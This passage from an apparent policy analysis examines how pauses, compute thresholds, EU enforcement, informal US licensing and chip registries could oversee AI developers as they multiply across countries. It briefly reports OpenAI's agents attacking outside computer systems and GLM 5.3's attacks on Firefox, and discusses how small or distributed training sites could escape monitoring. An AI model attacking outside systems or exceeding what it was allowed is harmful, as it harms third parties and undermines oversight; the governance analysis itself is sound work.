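Most lags measured in 2026 were between three and eight months. If the leaders stopped completely with a three-month lead, the follower would have to slow to between a quarter and an eighth of its previous speed for the lead to last the one or two years that Amodei wants. Whether this is realistic is unknown, because nobody knows how much the best Chinese developers depend on the leaders. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that at least one of them would slow down considerably. The leaders' unreleased models would add some time.

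The leaders could also slow down instead of stopping. If they continue at a fraction *g* of their former speed, the gap closes at a rate of *r* − *g*:

T = L / (*r* − *g*)

If the leaders slowed to half speed, a three-month lead over an independent follower would last six months. If the follower slowed to three-quarters speed, the lead would last a year, and if it slowed to half, it would never catch up. This makes Amodei's preference for pacing over a pause easier to understand, though a month at half speed gives safety researchers less extra time than a month's pause.

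The number of developers matters because the pause lasts only until the fastest outsider catches up. If five independent outsiders each have a 10 percent chance of catching up within a year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. With twenty outsiders, it is 88 percent. The number matters much less if they all depend on the same American chips and models, because their chances then rise and fall together.

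Export controls and safeguards against distillation would lengthen a pause by slowing these followers, but they may also make China less willing to join one. In the race model, they make the race safer by increasing the leader's advantage, but they probably also increase enmity, which makes it more dangerous. Controls are therefore most useful while there is no prospect of an agreement with China. If China's leading developers agreed to slow down, the length of the pause would depend on the next developer outside the agreement, which would probably be further behind.

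## Overseeing many developers in many countries

Limits on the speed of AI development, licences and treaties can restrain only the developers that officials know about. Officials know whom to watch while three companies in one country lead the field, but they would need a rule for finding fifty capable developers in a dozen countries. Governments that have written such rules mostly rely on the amount of computing power used to train a model.

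### Thresholds on training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and releasing the weights for free does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

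American federal rules used a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used the same figure to define "controlled models". Neither is still in force, but California's Senate Bill 53 keeps the figure. South Korea also uses 10^26, but a model must meet two other conditions as well. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model between the two thresholds is classed as posing systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean class. Mistral's Large 4, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, is one example.

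Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute as a test because developers can estimate it before training a model. Testing capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Regulators have to trust the developer's compute estimate, however, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU rules nor the former US rules included an independent technical way to check it.

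### Forecasts and actual counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will cross each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would be used to train released models, and that developers would keep dividing this training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run instead and assumed that the compute used for the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year.

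| Source | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's list of known models, up to mid-2025 | 33, and perhaps 22 more | 2 |
| Epoch AI's projection for the start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

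The list is too old to test the forecasts properly, and it omits models that developers never announced. Developers would have had to add about 28 models above 10^26 in eighteen months to meet the middle projection for 2027. That projection now looks too high, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. The lower projection of 10 may be closer. The forecasts for 10^25 look more reliable, because even developers well behind the frontier now exceed that threshold.

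For a supervisor, the number of companies matters more than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The effective number of developers is about seven. The list also includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which few people would name as a candidate to build AGI.

### Two ways a fixed threshold fails

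A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. Large 4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling both exceeded the EU's threshold, though they are well behind the frontier.

The threshold also misses capable models whose developers used better methods. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used only about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in about 16 months.

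Correcting one of these failures makes the other worse. Regulators would have to lower the threshold sixfold each year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it four- to fivefold each year to keep covering only models near the frontier. After two years, the two thresholds would be about 700-fold apart. The lower one suits dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, while the higher one suits a regulator with few staff who mainly wants to see new capabilities first.

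A developer can also make a trained model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 operations of training when a model answers in one pass may require only 10^24 if the model can reason longer and try many answers. Neither the EU threshold nor the old American one counts the compute a model uses to answer.

Companies that adapt open-weight models pose another problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, an adapter takes on a developer's duties if its further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Cursor would be well over the limit if Lee Robinson's figure is right, because its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for the base model. But if another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, at about 5 percent of V3's training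 cost, it would have stayed far below the limit.

Kumar and Manning consider a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 models each year. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, and the threshold would miss even more of the efficient models. Regulators could instead supervise any company that spends more than a set amount on AI compute each year. This would cover Anthropic however cheaply it trained each model, but would miss a small company that had obtained a leader's methods.

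### The EU's powers

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models and order a developer to reduce risks. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but it can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

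The office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, a Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

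The fines would affect developers very differently. A fine of three percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue would be about $2.4 billion. Mistral's revenue in 2024 was about $30 million, so a €15 million fine would have taken more than half of it. A foreign developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe may have no assets there for the Commission to seize, and a recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded.

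Staffing is another limit. In July the Commission announced a new team of 38 officials to deal with AI risks (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general models by 2030. That would be about one person for each model that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

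The EU's AI Act has two gaps that matter particularly for AGI. It excludes systems that developers supply only for military or national-security purposes, so it might not cover a defence ministry's AGI project. It also generally does not apply until a developer makes a model available in the EU or uses it there to serve customers. A company that kept its first AGI inside an American laboratory to speed up its own research could plausibly argue that the rules did not yet apply.

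### The informal American system

The US government has more direct power over the leaders, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. It uses this power largely through informal requests and export law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, but that same month the government restricted Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

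Officials can act quickly under an informal system when they deal with only three or four companies. But companies have to guess what will trigger a restriction, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. With fifty developers, officials could not negotiate over each model release, and developers without a close relationship with the government would have little reason to volunteer. The system also gives the U.S. government no early access to models from Moonshot or Mistral.

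### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU. They found 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, of which 85, or 22 percent, were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

Most of these rules apply to users of a model rather than the company that trained it. This makes sense for countries whose AI comes from abroad, since a bank regulator in Abu Dhabi can give orders to local banks but not to OpenAI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to test AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. For example, the British institute that measured the hacking abilities of Kimi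 K3 has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

Companies can comply closely with rules that have little legal force. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because they want government contracts. This pressure might work well on Japanese developers but poorly on foreign ones.

A country that gained a frontier developer would for the first time have authority over the company that decides how to train the model. It could demand access before training began, inspect the data centre and refuse permission to release. Few middle powers have laws ready for this:

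- France would rely on the EU, which already has authority over Mistral. The French government has no binding rules of its own for general models.
- South Korea has its own law, but a late entrant could easily fall outside its strictest class. Besides using 10^26 operations, a model must be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A Korean company that built AGI cheaply, several years after the first, might fail the first two tests.
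- Britain and Canada test models by agreement with developers. Both would probably need new legislation to require tests.
- The United Arab Emirates created a federal AI authority with enforcement powers in June 2026. But the state runs one of the country's main developers and has close ties to another, so it would partly be supervising itself.

A government that had spent billions on a national developer would also be reluctant to delay that developer's best model. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding rules for developers, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary ones. They do not claim that having an industry causes weaker rules, and South Korea is an exception to the pattern. But the pattern suggests that if developers spread across more countries, each could end up with a lenient regulator.

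### Tools for a growing number of developers

| Tool | With a few developers | With fifty or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chips and data centres | Covers every large training run if records are complete | Still covers large sites, but misses more and more capable models |
| Evaluators inside companies | About 18 people for three companies | About 300 people, and some companies refuse |
| Conditions for market access | Strong, because the leaders want European customers | Weak against free models and developers that sell only at home |
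| Treaty bodies | Few governments need to agree | More countries to inspect, though few control the chip supply |

Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner. Inspectors would check random chips in person. If an owner has diverted 1 percent of its registered chips, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. An inspector could also send a chip a mathematical challenge over the network without learning anything about the owner's data. A late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. But neither method finds chips that never entered the registry, and smugglers had already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China by the end of 2025.

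Evaluators inside a company can see things that chip records don't show, including new methods and unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Placing six evaluators at each of fifty developers would take 300 people with skills that the developers also want to hire. A law could require access, but training enough evaluators would take time. A sensible regulator would place evaluators in the few most capable companies and use cheaper outside tests for the rest.

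A large market can influence developers in other countries by setting conditions for access. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how far this influence goes. One is that a company can train one model for the whole world and write more documents for European customers, so EU rules barely affect how it builds the model. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere because making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for measures such as securing the weights during training, which a company cannot do for Europe alone. Access conditions affect only developers that want to sell in that market.

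Treaty bodies could combine the other tools. Belfield suggests an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would check national regulators and share the benefits of AI. A second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified regulator, giving countries that want chips a strong reason to join. The few countries that control the chip supply could start without the others, which would partly avoid the problem of getting many countries to ratify a treaty.

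Proposals differ widely on what to restrict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Only four set compute thresholds, and their outright bans start at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One of the strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training above 10^24 operations, less than DeepSeek used for V3, and monitor runs above 10^22. Inspectors would test models from the monitored runs to see how much methods had improved, then adjust the thresholds. This would address rising efficiency directly, but the monitoring would be very burdensome. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could complete 10^22 operations in about a week, so inspectors would have to watch university departments as well as AI companies.

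### Whether dispersal makes oversight unworkable

The first argument that oversight will fail is that inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 29,000 H100s and 100 days to train will need about 4,800 chips after one year, 800 after two and 130 after three. A cluster of 130 chips draws about 200 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading training across many locations would further weaken oversight that looks for large sites.

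Belfield wrote that the proposals would be much less convincing if AI stopped depending so heavily on ever larger amounts of compute, for example because algorithms improved greatly. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this has begun to happen.

Defenders of oversight can point to the concentrated supply chain for AI chips. According to Belfield, many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. New developers in Seoul, Paris and Abu Dhabi would still buy chips from the same few suppliers. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training methods do not reduce the total compute a developer needs, and that the hyperscalers will probably keep their lead.

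Chips also matter after training, because a small developer with an AGI but only a few hundred chips could run far fewer copies of it than Google could. Running fewer copies limits some dangers, such as a rapid takeover of an industry, more than others. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which shows that a capable model can do some kinds of damage with very little compute.

The two sides are partly describing different periods. Suppose that inspectors can watch every site with at least 1,000 H100s. If the first AGI needs C chips for 100 days and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a follower could train an equally capable system at an unwatched site after

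T = log(C / 1,000) / log(*g*) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | First AGI takes 10^26 operations | First AGI takes 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have filled at most 16,000 sites of 1,000 each, which an international agency could conceivably inspect. Monitoring every group of 16 chips could mean inspecting up to a million sites. The real delay would be longer if the leaders kept their methods secret, and shorter if a developer had a stock of unregistered chips.

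Chip oversight could therefore add a few years between the first AGI and the point at which almost any determined company could train one undetected. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences against hacking and biological weapons, which would help regardless of who developed AGI next. If AGI arrives late, governments might not have the same bottlenecks in the chip supply to work with. China is already building its own chip supply, and by 2045 an agreement on chips might need China's support as much as that of the United States.
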